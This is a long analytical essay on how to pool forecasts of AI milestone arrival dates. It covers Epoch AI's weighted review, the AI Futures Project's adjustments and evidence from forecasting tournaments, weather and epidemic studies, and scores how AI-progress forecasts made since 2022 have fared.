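Epoch AI's January 2023 review of timeline forecasts is the most detailed example of judgemental weighting. It divided the forecasts into outputs of explicit models and judgements by people, and eight staff members weighted each group separately. The judgements came from Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters; Metaculus; Cotra; Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy; and an AI Impacts survey of 738 machine learning researchers. The models included an "insights-based" model, which estimates what fraction of the necessary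 discoveries researchers have already made and assumes the rest will come at a steady rate, and a model that estimates when scientists could simulate a whole human brain.

| Forecast | Range of staff weights | Average weight | Arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Bio anchors | 0.14–0.83 | 0.50 | 47% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.08–0.50 | 0.28 | 11% |
| Growth-mode shifts | 0.04–0.29 | 0.16 | 8% |
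| Insights-based model | 0–0.15 | 0.03 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0–0.07 | 0.03 | 25% |
| **Judgements** | | | |
| Samotsvety | 0.24–0.55 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.14–0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Cotra | 0.05–0.47 | 0.17 | 60% |
| Karnofsky | 0.02–0.25 | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.01–0.18 | 0.08 | 40% |

Epoch pooled the models linearly, which gave a 27% chance by 2050 and a median of 2089. Each model starts from different assumptions, so Epoch used the law of total probability, with the weights representing the chance that each model's assumptions hold. It pooled the judgements by the geometric mean of odds, which gave a 57% chance by 2050 and a median of 2045. The human forecasters had already considered everything they knew, so Epoch treated the task as combining their information and followed what it considered best forecasting practice.

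The staff answered a different question for each group. For models, they gave the probability that the assumptions and methodology were essentially accurate. For people, they gave the probability that the forecaster was well calibrated on this problem. Epoch then rescaled the weights to add to one, and this removes any doubt about the whole list. Suppose, for illustration, that a staff member thought there was only a 40% chance that any of the five models was right, divided among them in the average proportions. The remaining 60% needs a forecast of its own. If we use the human forecasters' 57%, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.4 × 29% + 0.6 × 57%, or 46%. Rescaling gives 29% instead, where 29% is the weighted average of the model figures in the table. (Epoch's 27% is slightly different because it fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and pooled the curves.)

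Epoch warned that the models' combined timeline was sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". Its table allows a partial check, and the last two rows use the weights of the staff members who gave bio anchors the most and the least:

| Models only, arrival by 2050 | Averaging probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average staff weights | 29% | 24% |
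| Bio anchors at 0.83 | 41% | 39% |
| Bio anchors at 0.14 | 16% | 13% |

Changing the rule moves the answer by two to five points, while switching to another staff member's weights moves it by about 25 points. Both rules give 51% by 2100 at the average weights, and both give 57% by 2050 for the human forecasters. So for these two rules and these dates, the weights matter much more than the rule, contrary to Epoch's remark.

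The rules agree here because none of the models is close to certain, with probabilities by 2100 ranging from 15% to 88%. The invented pair's ten-year probabilities are 18% and 99.87%, which the same two rules combine into 59% and 93%. The choice of rule therefore matters far more with a modern sharp forecast than it did with Epoch's list.

Epoch's remark is more plausible if averaging dates is one of the options. The insights-based model's median is after 3000 and two others are after 2100, so the weighted average of the five medians must be 2101 or later, while the linear pool's median was 2089. If Davidson's median is set at 2383, as in the simplest version of the formula, the average is at least 2181.

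### Mixing and adjusting at the AI Futures Project

In August 2026, each of the AI Futures Project's three forecasters assigned weights to the coding uplift, revenue and time horizon anchors, and the model mixed the resulting forecasts in those proportions. This is a linear pool of three versions of one model, one for each anchor. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight because the level an Automated Coder would need is clearer for uplift than for the other anchors, and because uplift minus one grows more nearly exponentially with effective compute. Time horizons are easier to measure, and they track coding ability more directly than revenue does.

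Each forecaster then adjusted the mixture by judgement. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and cut them to 60% and 80%. Halstead's reasons included unknown unknowns and the possibility that AI systems' poor judgement or misalignment would become the bottleneck. Lifland also moved the forecast later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo made the forecast slightly more confident because the three anchors agreed. A linear pool would not do this, because mixing identical forecasts returns the same forecast.

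Lifland had some evidence for adjusting this way. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement to *AI 2027*, forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder. Lifland's two models gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but Lifland's final median was 2030. Within a month, corrections had moved the later model's median to March 2030, and the team later found a coding error that had made one model's median about nine months too early. Those corrections supported the adjustment, but one forecaster's record on one milestone is too little evidence to show how large such adjustments should be.

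### Is the adjustment a hidden base rate?

Moving a model's probabilities down at every date looks like giving some weight to a second, much slower forecast. We can test this on Halstead's figures, treating "nearly 90%" as 90%. Counting from August 2026, the invented broad forecast gives 3.5% by January 2030 and 14.4% by January 2035. The weight *v* on it that turns the model's figures into Halstead's solves

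0.60 = (1 − v) × 0.70 + v × 0.035

0.80 = (1 − v) × 0.90 + v × 0.144.

The first equation gives 15% and the second 13%, so a single weight of about 14% reproduces both adjustments fairly well.

Halstead's published 90% quantile, January 2050, provides another check. If we draw a lognormal through the model's two probabilities and mix it with the broad forecast, giving the latter 14% weight, the mixture reaches 90% in 2048. A single wider lognormal through 60% and 80% would reach 90% in 2043. The mixture fits better, though with so few published points, other slow forecasts with different weights would fit too.

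Lifland's 2025 adjustment also can't come from weighting the two models alone. The median of a linear pool always falls between the earliest and latest medians of its components, so no weighting of models with medians in 2027 and 2028 can give a median of 2030. Lifland and Jurkovic say that their final forecasts also allow for outside influences such as geopolitics and the economy, and Lifland gave weight to missing factors. Those are reasons to add a third, later forecast, but also to delay the dates in the first two.

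Some adjustments to a model's forecast, however, don't resemble mixing in a base rate. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had kept the model's median but widened the forecast in both directions, partly because of an intuition that the milestone was close. Mixing in a slow base rate can't raise the probability of arrival within a year. Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid 2032 and the 90% quantile from 2062 to 2085, partly to account for data bottlenecks, which would delay arrival even if the rest of the model were right. Averaging the log dates of two forecasts would represent such a delay better than a linear pool.

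Stating the slow forecast and its weight would help with later updates. If January 2030 passes without an Automated Coder, the model alone would give a 67% chance of arrival in the next five years. In the reconstructed pool, the model's weight would fall from 86% to 66%, and the combined chance would be 48%. Halstead's published figures imply a similar chance, (80 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 50%. An explicit pool would also let others replace the slow forecast with one they prefer.

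Before combining one of these published forecasts with a base rate, a reader should find out whether the published forecast is the model's output or the forecaster's adjusted view. If the reconstruction is right, an equal-weight pool of Halstead's adjusted forecast and the broad one would put 57% of the weight on the broad forecast, because the adjusted forecast already gives it 14% weight. For an equal-weight pool to give the base rate exactly half, it would have to use the unadjusted model.

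## What forecasting tournaments show about the rules

Forecasting tournaments make it possible to compare pooling rules directly, because many people answer the same questions and the answers soon become known. Averaging log odds usually beats averaging probabilities, though by a small margin, and extremizing has a mixed record. Few of the comparisons involve arrival dates. The comparison closest to the AI problem comes from weather forecasting.

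### Geopolitical questions

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a rule for combining forecasts on predictions from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. The rule averages the log odds and multiplies the result by a factor, which extremizes the forecast away from 50%. With the factor fitted to the data, the rule had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and the beta-transformed linear pool. Averaging the log odds without the factor also beat the mean and the median, but did worse than some of the more complex methods.

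According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a LessWrong post that discusses the study, the best-fitting factor was between 1.161 and 3.921. If the forecasters' average log odds correspond to a 70% chance, the lower factor gives 73% and the upper one 97%. The post also notes that the forecasts did not follow the distribution the researchers had assumed, so the case for the rule depends on how well it scored rather than on its derivation.

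For the invented pair, averaging log odds gave a 45% chance of arrival within five years and 93% within ten. Multiplying the averaged log odds by the upper factor, 3.921, changes these to 30% and 99.996%. The ten-year figure is then higher than the sharp forecast's 99.87%, even though the other forecast gives only 18%. Extremizing is meant for forecasters who hold separate pieces of evidence, which doesn't describe a base-rate forecaster who has heard about a structural model and doubts it.

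### Resolved questions on Metaculus

A larger comparison used 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. The analyst scored each rule twice, once counting all forecasters equally and once giving more weight to recent forecasts, as Metaculus does. Lower is better in every column:

| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent forecasts count more | Log penalty, equal weights | Log penalty, recent forecasts count more |
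|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Averaging log odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Averaging log odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.430 | 0.386 |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.409 | 0.368 |

Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities in all four columns. Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 made almost no difference to the Brier score but clearly worsened the log score, probably because the log score penalizes a few confident misses much more heavily. The Metaculus community was underconfident before about 2020 and better calibrated afterwards, so an extremizing factor fitted to the early questions would have been too large for the later ones.

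The last row of the table is the geometric mean of probabilities without rescaling, so its probabilities for "yes" and "no" don't generally add up to 100%. A commenter on *Aggregating forecasts* gives the example of two forecasters who put the chance of rain at 80% and 99%. The rule gives 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, while averaging the log odds gives 95.2% and 4.8%. The rule always pulls the answer towards "no", which seems to have helped because Metaculus users at the time tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". It lost its advantage when another forecaster reversed every question so that "yes" became "no". That forecaster had suggested the rule for communities with a known bias towards "yes", but withdrew the endorsement after it failed to beat averaging log odds in a later test.

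Weighting mattered more than the choice of rule. Counting recent forecasts more heavily lowered the Brier score of the averaged probabilities by 0.016. Switching from averaging probabilities to averaging log odds lowered it by 0.008 with equal weights and by 0.006 with recency weights. On the 330 most recent questions in a later test, the two rules differed by only 0.004. Metaculus's own algorithm, which also accounts for each forecaster's skill, scored 0.110 on 722 questions, better than any method in the table, though it has done less well since.

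The gaps are small partly because most tournament forecasts are moderate. In a simulation with ten forecasts per question, averaging probabilities and averaging log odds typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points when the forecasts lay between 10% and 90%, but by as much as 18 points when they ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%. In a 1978 experiment, eleven groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, mostly with probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the two rules did about equally well. The rules differ by 34 points for the invented pair at ten years, and tournaments provide the least evidence about such cases, where the choice of rule matters most.

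### Epidemic models

Disease forecasts are closer to forecasts of arrival dates, since they are whole distributions and often come from explicit models. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares the linear pool with quantile averaging for situations where nobody can score either rule. Many epidemic projections assume a scenario, such as a mask policy, that never happens exactly as specified, so comparing them with actual case counts reveals little about the model. Forecasts of AI progress that assume no deliberate slowdown have the same problem, because if governments do slow AI development, a late arrival will not show that the forecast was wrong.

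Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice between the linear pool and quantile averaging should depend on why the models disagree. They favor the linear pool if each model describes a different possible future, and quantile averaging if the models are noisy estimates of the same distribution.

Another method, trimming, drops the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each value and averages the rest. It needs no past data and narrows a pooled forecast that is too wide. With only two forecasts, though, it leaves nothing to average.

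Two applied studies support combining epidemic models, but neither shows which rule is best. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* reports that in late 2021 and throughout 2022, combined projections for COVID-19 in England fitted the data more closely than the individual models did. The combination did worst around the peaks and troughs of the epidemic waves. That is a concern for AI forecasts because base-rate forecasters worry about breaks in the current trend, which a structural model may miss.

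In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, the range between an individual model's 25% and 75% quantiles tended to be less than half as wide as the combined forecast's. The extra width affected the advice. For a county with 200 hospital beds, staying closed and a two-week intervention gave similar median peaks, but the chance of running out of beds was 11% under the first policy and 34% under the second. The invented pair disagrees far more than those models did. The sharp forecast's range between the same quantiles is 1.6 years, about 6% of the equal-weight linear pool's 27 years.

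### Predicting the first hard freeze

The frost study by Cunen and colleagues is the best available test on arrival dates. They predicted the first autumn day with an average temperature below 0°C at 103 sites in Norway and neighboring parts of Fennoscandia, for each year from 1999 to 2018. They made every prediction as of October 1, using a month-old seasonal forecast that ran through the end of December and a day-old subseasonal forecast that ran for 46 days. For each year and site, they fitted the pool's parameters to the other 19 years.

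The seasonal forecast resembles a base rate, because it predicted frost dates barely better than the site's historical record. The subseasonal forecast had newer and more specific information but a short range, much like a structural model of AI progress. The penalties below are Brier scores averaged over the days from October to December, where lower is better. The first column gives scores after the researchers corrected each source using local temperature records, and the second gives scores without that correction.

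| Forecast | Corrected sources | Raw sources |
|---|---|---|
| Historical record of frost dates | 0.0753 | 0.0753 |
| Seasonal forecast alone | 0.0748 | 0.0941 |
| Subseasonal forecast alone | 0.0854 | 0.1239 |
| Linear pool, fitted weight | 0.0723 | 0.0837 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.0747 | 0.0918 |
| Gaussian pool, fitted weight only | 0.0726 | 0.0838 |
| Hazard blending | 0.0735 | 0.0829 |
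| Gaussian pool, three parameters | 0.0762 | 0.0772 |
| Beta-transformed pool, three parameters | 0.0760 | 0.0745 |

With corrected sources, the linear pool with a fitted weight had the lowest penalty, about 3% below the better single forecast. Cunen and colleagues think the three-parameter pools scored worse than the historical record because they overfitted the 19 years of data.

The equal-weight linear pool was no better than the seasonal forecast alone (0.0747 against 0.0748). The subseasonal forecast was 14% worse than the seasonal one on average, and equal weights gave it too much influence at the sites where it did badly. In the researchers' simulations, equal weighting did especially poorly whenever one source was biased or much less informative than the other. The fitted weight helped because it varied by location. In the north and the inland east, where frost comes early, the subseasonal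 forecast did well and received a high weight. On the coast, frost often comes after the subseasonal forecast ends, so the seasonal forecast received most of the weight and the pool did about as well as the seasonal forecast alone.

Correcting the sources' biases cut the seasonal forecast's penalty by 0.019, and pooling the corrected forecasts cut it by only another 0.0025. When the researchers pooled the uncorrected forecasts, the result beat both sources, but every rule except the beta-transformed pool still did worse than the historical base rate.

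The frost study is also a rough test of averaging probabilities against averaging log odds. The Gaussian pool with only a fitted weight averages positions on a bell curve at each date, which gives results much like averaging log odds. Its penalty was 0.0726, against 0.0723 for the linear pool, which averages probabilities. Choosing between fitted and equal weights made eight times as much difference as choosing between these two rules.

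The subseasonal forecast predicted frost too early even after correction, and the seasonal forecast predicted it somewhat too late, but their linear pool looked well calibrated. Pooling a structural model that is too early with a base rate that is too late could have a similar effect, but no one can check that in advance for a single milestone. The frost result is also less certain than it might seem from 103 sites over 20 years, because one cold October affects many sites at once.

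### AI forecasting systems

Developers often run an AI forecasting system several times on the same question, so they have to pool the answers. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested pooling on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half from data series such as stock prices. Murphy's system, BLF, searches the web in several steps and records a probability and a summary of the evidence at each step. The questions had already resolved, so Murphy restricted the searches to earlier pages. An audit found later information in about 1.5% of the results the system used.

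Murphy averaged the log odds of five runs and also tried shrinking the average towards 50%:

ℓ_pool = α × average ℓ, where α = max(f, 1 − c × σ).

Here σ is the spread of the runs' log odds, so the pool becomes less confident when the runs disagree. Murphy chose *f* and *c* by leaving out one question at a time and checking the predictions for it. The best choice was an α of 1, which means no shrinkage. More runs improved the score, and averaging log odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities. Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and a constant to the pooled log odds, also gave no clear overall gain, though an earlier test with another language model had shown small gains.

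One question was whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Four of the five runs did not account for the site's use of fixed map images, which someone has to edit by hand. The fifth did, and gave 28%. The average of the five was 57%, and the answer was no. Averaging does not identify which run used the decisive fact, and the same problem arises when one of several AI forecasters knows something the others don't.

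Murphy also tested shrinkage towards a starting probability, which was the market price if there was one and 50% otherwise. A language model rated how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. Murphy turned the ratings into log odds, added them up, multiplied the total by a factor α and added the result to the starting log odds. An α of 1 would count the evidence in full. Across eight versions of the procedure, the best α was never above 0.35, and in one version it was zero. Using an α of 1 would have counted overlapping search results several times, or given the ratings too much weight.

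The best version had a Brier score of 0.117, compared with 0.136 for the starting probability and 0.088 for the system's own judgement. Murphy used only 80 questions and picked α on those same questions, so its exact value means little. The sharp forecast implies evidence that multiplies the broad forecast's five-year odds by 123. With an α of 0.35, that evidence would multiply the odds by 5.4, giving a 28% chance of arrival within five years instead of 90%.

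Forecasts that used specific evidence beat base rates on ForecastBench. On questions from data series, base rates alone scored 0.174 and the full system scored 0.139 (lower is better). Giving the system the base rate too made a negligible difference, because it could find better data by searching. But most of these questions resolved within 90 days, and recent data are much more useful for predicting the next month than the next decade.

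Other evidence suggests that base rates help AI systems. After Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament for forecasting bots, 40% of the makers of the top 15 bots said they explicitly calculated base rates, compared with 7% in the lower half of the prize winners. Bots that capped their probabilities at a minimum and maximum, the opposite of extremizing, also tended to score better. Both findings are correlations from a small survey, and the better bot makers probably did many other things differently.

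### How far this carries over to AI milestones

Tournaments' main advantage over the AI problem is that they have many more forecasts to combine. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separates the effects of pooling into bias, information and noise. The median Metaculus question has 78 forecasters, so pooling can cancel a lot of individual noise and gather scattered information. Averaging one base-rate forecast with one structural model does little of either. The gap between the two depends mainly on whether the model works, and averaging does not resolve that.

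The analyst who recommended averaging log odds by default after the Metaculus comparison advised averaging probabilities instead when models make mutually exclusive assumptions. One example was a pair of AI timelines, one assuming that transformative AI comes from methods like today's and the other that it comes from emulated brains. The analyst also advised against extremizing when the forecasts come from different approaches. Neither piece of advice has been tested on long-range forecasts.

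The scores also average over many questions, so a rare but very bad miss barely changes them. Suppose the question for the invented pair is whether AI will reach the milestone within twenty years. Averaging log odds gives 99.9% and averaging probabilities gives 68%. The log-odds pool scores 0.38 better if the answer is yes and 5.5 worse if it is no. Averaging log odds therefore has the higher expected score only for someone who puts the chance of no arrival within twenty years below about 6%. On Metaculus, averaging log odds with recency weights gained 0.022 per question, so a single miss of 5.5 would cancel the gain from about 250 ordinary questions.

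The lesson from the frost study applies better to AI forecasts, because it concerns dates and two different kinds of source. Pooling helped there when the researchers could correct each source and learn where to trust it, which took 19 years of past data at every site. Forecasters of AI milestones have no comparable record, so their situation is closer to the equal-weight row of the table, where pooling did not improve on the better source. They also don't know which of their sources is better. In the frost data, equal weights would still have helped someone who might otherwise have picked the subseasonal forecast, cutting the penalty from 0.0854 to 0.0747.

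## How forecasts of AI progress have fared since 2022

The closest AI equivalent to the frost study's 19 years of data is about four years of short-range forecasts, mostly of benchmark scores, company revenue and the length of tasks AI systems can finish. Most forecasters underestimated progress, while the most aggressive ones have sometimes overestimated it and sometimes underestimated it.

### The 2022 tournament

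The XPT's 169 participants answered 172 questions in 2022, and 38 of these had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to four AI results that came true. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters':

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
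|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The four likelihood ratios multiply to about 65 in the experts' favor, so under Bayes' rule, someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 would now give the experts 98.5% of the weight.

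That figure is far too high, because it treats the four results as independent. Better language models raised all four scores, so anyone who had already seen the MATH result would have found the MMLU result much less surprising. The correct ratio compares the probabilities each group would have given to all four results together. Suppose both groups thought AI would win the gold medal, the least likely result, only if it also achieved the other three. The joint probabilities are then 2.3% and 8.6%, the ratio is 3.7, and the experts' weight is 79%. If the four results provide as much evidence as two independent ones, the ratio is the square root of 65, or about 8, and the weight is 89%.

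The two groups are also only stand-ins for base-rate and model-based forecasts. Superforecasters tend to lean on base rates, and domain experts know more about the technology, but participants could use any method and spent months reading each other's arguments. Even the experts seem to have given Epoch's structural model no more than about a quarter of the weight, so their record is weak evidence of how such a model would have scored.

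The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

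The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat a rule that assumes no change, and no evidence that it beat extrapolating the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple rules. But the no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks.

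The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so a "yes" would multiply the odds that the experts are the better forecasters by nine, while a "no" would divide them by only 1.09 (0.99/0.91). Weights based on the groups' record on such questions would probably stay almost constant for long periods, with an occasional large jump.

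### Forecasters who expected fast progress

In a survey by the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Their views were much closer to the sharp forecast than those of most XPT participants. Epoch AI analyzed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score, the table gives both figures:

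| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

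The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. It missed by the most on Cybench, where some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that implied dangerous abilities. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, so another model might have scored higher.

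The respondents did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used outdated numbers for OpenAI and should have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, which gives at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew almost fivefold. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

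Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in several areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate, with a slight edge for those expecting later arrival that was not statistically significant. This is the most direct test of whether people with short timelines predict the near future better.

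### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the longest METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public.

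On May 8, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the horizon had passed the public's forecast for December and come within 24 minutes of the superforecasters' forecast of 3.5 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would have passed 3.5 hours about three weeks later.

The panel was wrong because the experts' median forecast matched the long-run trend, and the recent trend was already faster. The forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, or 210 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gives the same long-run rate for METR's tasks but found that the doubling time had fallen to about 135 days in 2025.

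In this survey the superforecasters expected faster AI progress than the experts did. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, against 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. A rule that treats superforecasters as the base-rate group would have assigned the two groups the wrong way round here.

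Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast the 50% time horizon instead. On January 14, 2026, the record was about five hours. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. This range nearly matches the gap between the two trends, since in twelve months a five-hour horizon grows to about 16 hours if it doubles every seven months and to 40 if it doubles every four.

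Within weeks of Cotra's January forecast, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Seven weeks after the forecast, Cotra's best guess for the end of the year had risen to over 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). If we treat the January forecast as lognormal, it implied about a 1% chance of a horizon that long.

The revision may have gone too far. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in November METR measured time horizons of about a human working week for the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If this is the 50% horizon and a working week is 40 hours, the trend reaches roughly 50 hours by the end of December. That is above Cotra's 80% quantile from January but only half of the revised figure. The comparison is loose because METR changed its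 set of tasks in between. Still, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was weak evidence for such a large revision, because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which made it hard to tell a faster trend from a single lucky measurement.

### Scoring the forecasters against each other

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would take 6 months took 6 to 18.

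Todd regards the leaders' error as small, but the invented sharp forecast gives only a 0.3% chance that the milestone arrives later than three times its median. A leader who predicted six months with that much confidence would have scored very badly if the milestone took eighteen, even though the leader's general view of AI was closer to the truth than a superforecaster's.

Todd's own forecasts of benchmark scores were higher than most but still too low. Todd expected AI systems to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 40% a year early and 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's account the two companies had passed $100 billion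 in July. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or progress would return to its earlier rate. Todd says his forecasts were too slow because he often chose a number halfway between the two, and progress stayed on the faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports this reading. It compares how well different curves predict data held back from the fitting, and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Choosing the midpoint was a sensible response to the uncertainty, but it matched neither trend. A forecast with a peak at each trend would have given the faster one its own probability.

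The largest miss on Todd's list is in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months later, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The invented broad forecast has the same median wait as the researchers' estimate, about 30 years, and gives a 1.2% chance of arrival within two years. Todd had given this milestone a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

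This is strong evidence against that particular forecast, but we can score a 2054 forecast in 2026 only because the event came early. Long-range questions on which AI has not yet succeeded are still open and cannot count in anyone's favor. Scoring only the resolved questions therefore favors whoever predicts early dates. Products that had not yet failed created the same bias for Taggart and colleagues.

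### The record of AI 2027 and its authors

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes claims specific enough to check, and at first the progress it predicted looked too fast. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. A commenter in the same discussion read the scenario's curve as reaching four hours by the end of that year, but the record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. Another commenter noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. By the end of the year, the best score had reached 80.9%.

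Greenblatt was also disappointed that month. There had been reasonable arguments that AI would reach an eight-hour 50% horizon by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Someone weighting forecasts by the latest results in August 2025 would have shifted weight away from the fastest ones.

By August 2026, overall progress had run at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, according to an AI Futures Project figure that Todd cites. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive three to ten months late. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts available. It underestimated some things, such as revenue. Its largest AI company had $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, while Anthropic had around $65 billion. *AI 2027* described the path its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Progress was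 therefore slightly behind that path but ahead of their median forecast, which is the one they would have put into a pool.

In November, the error went in the other direction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the main result of METR's investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use.

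In August, the model used by Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup as large as 1.7x. They judged that this speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. All of them now expect one in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

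The evidence behind this revision is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If we apply the 80% share to the ends of METR's range, the AI-driven speedup could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4. At 1.2, the August model would not have failed badly. The assessment also covers only one company.

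Lifland and colleagues supported the new dates with several simple extrapolations, which put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These are not independent confirmations, since some start from the same METR report and others use Anthropic's own figures on automation and on how much AI speeds up its staff. Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too bullish.

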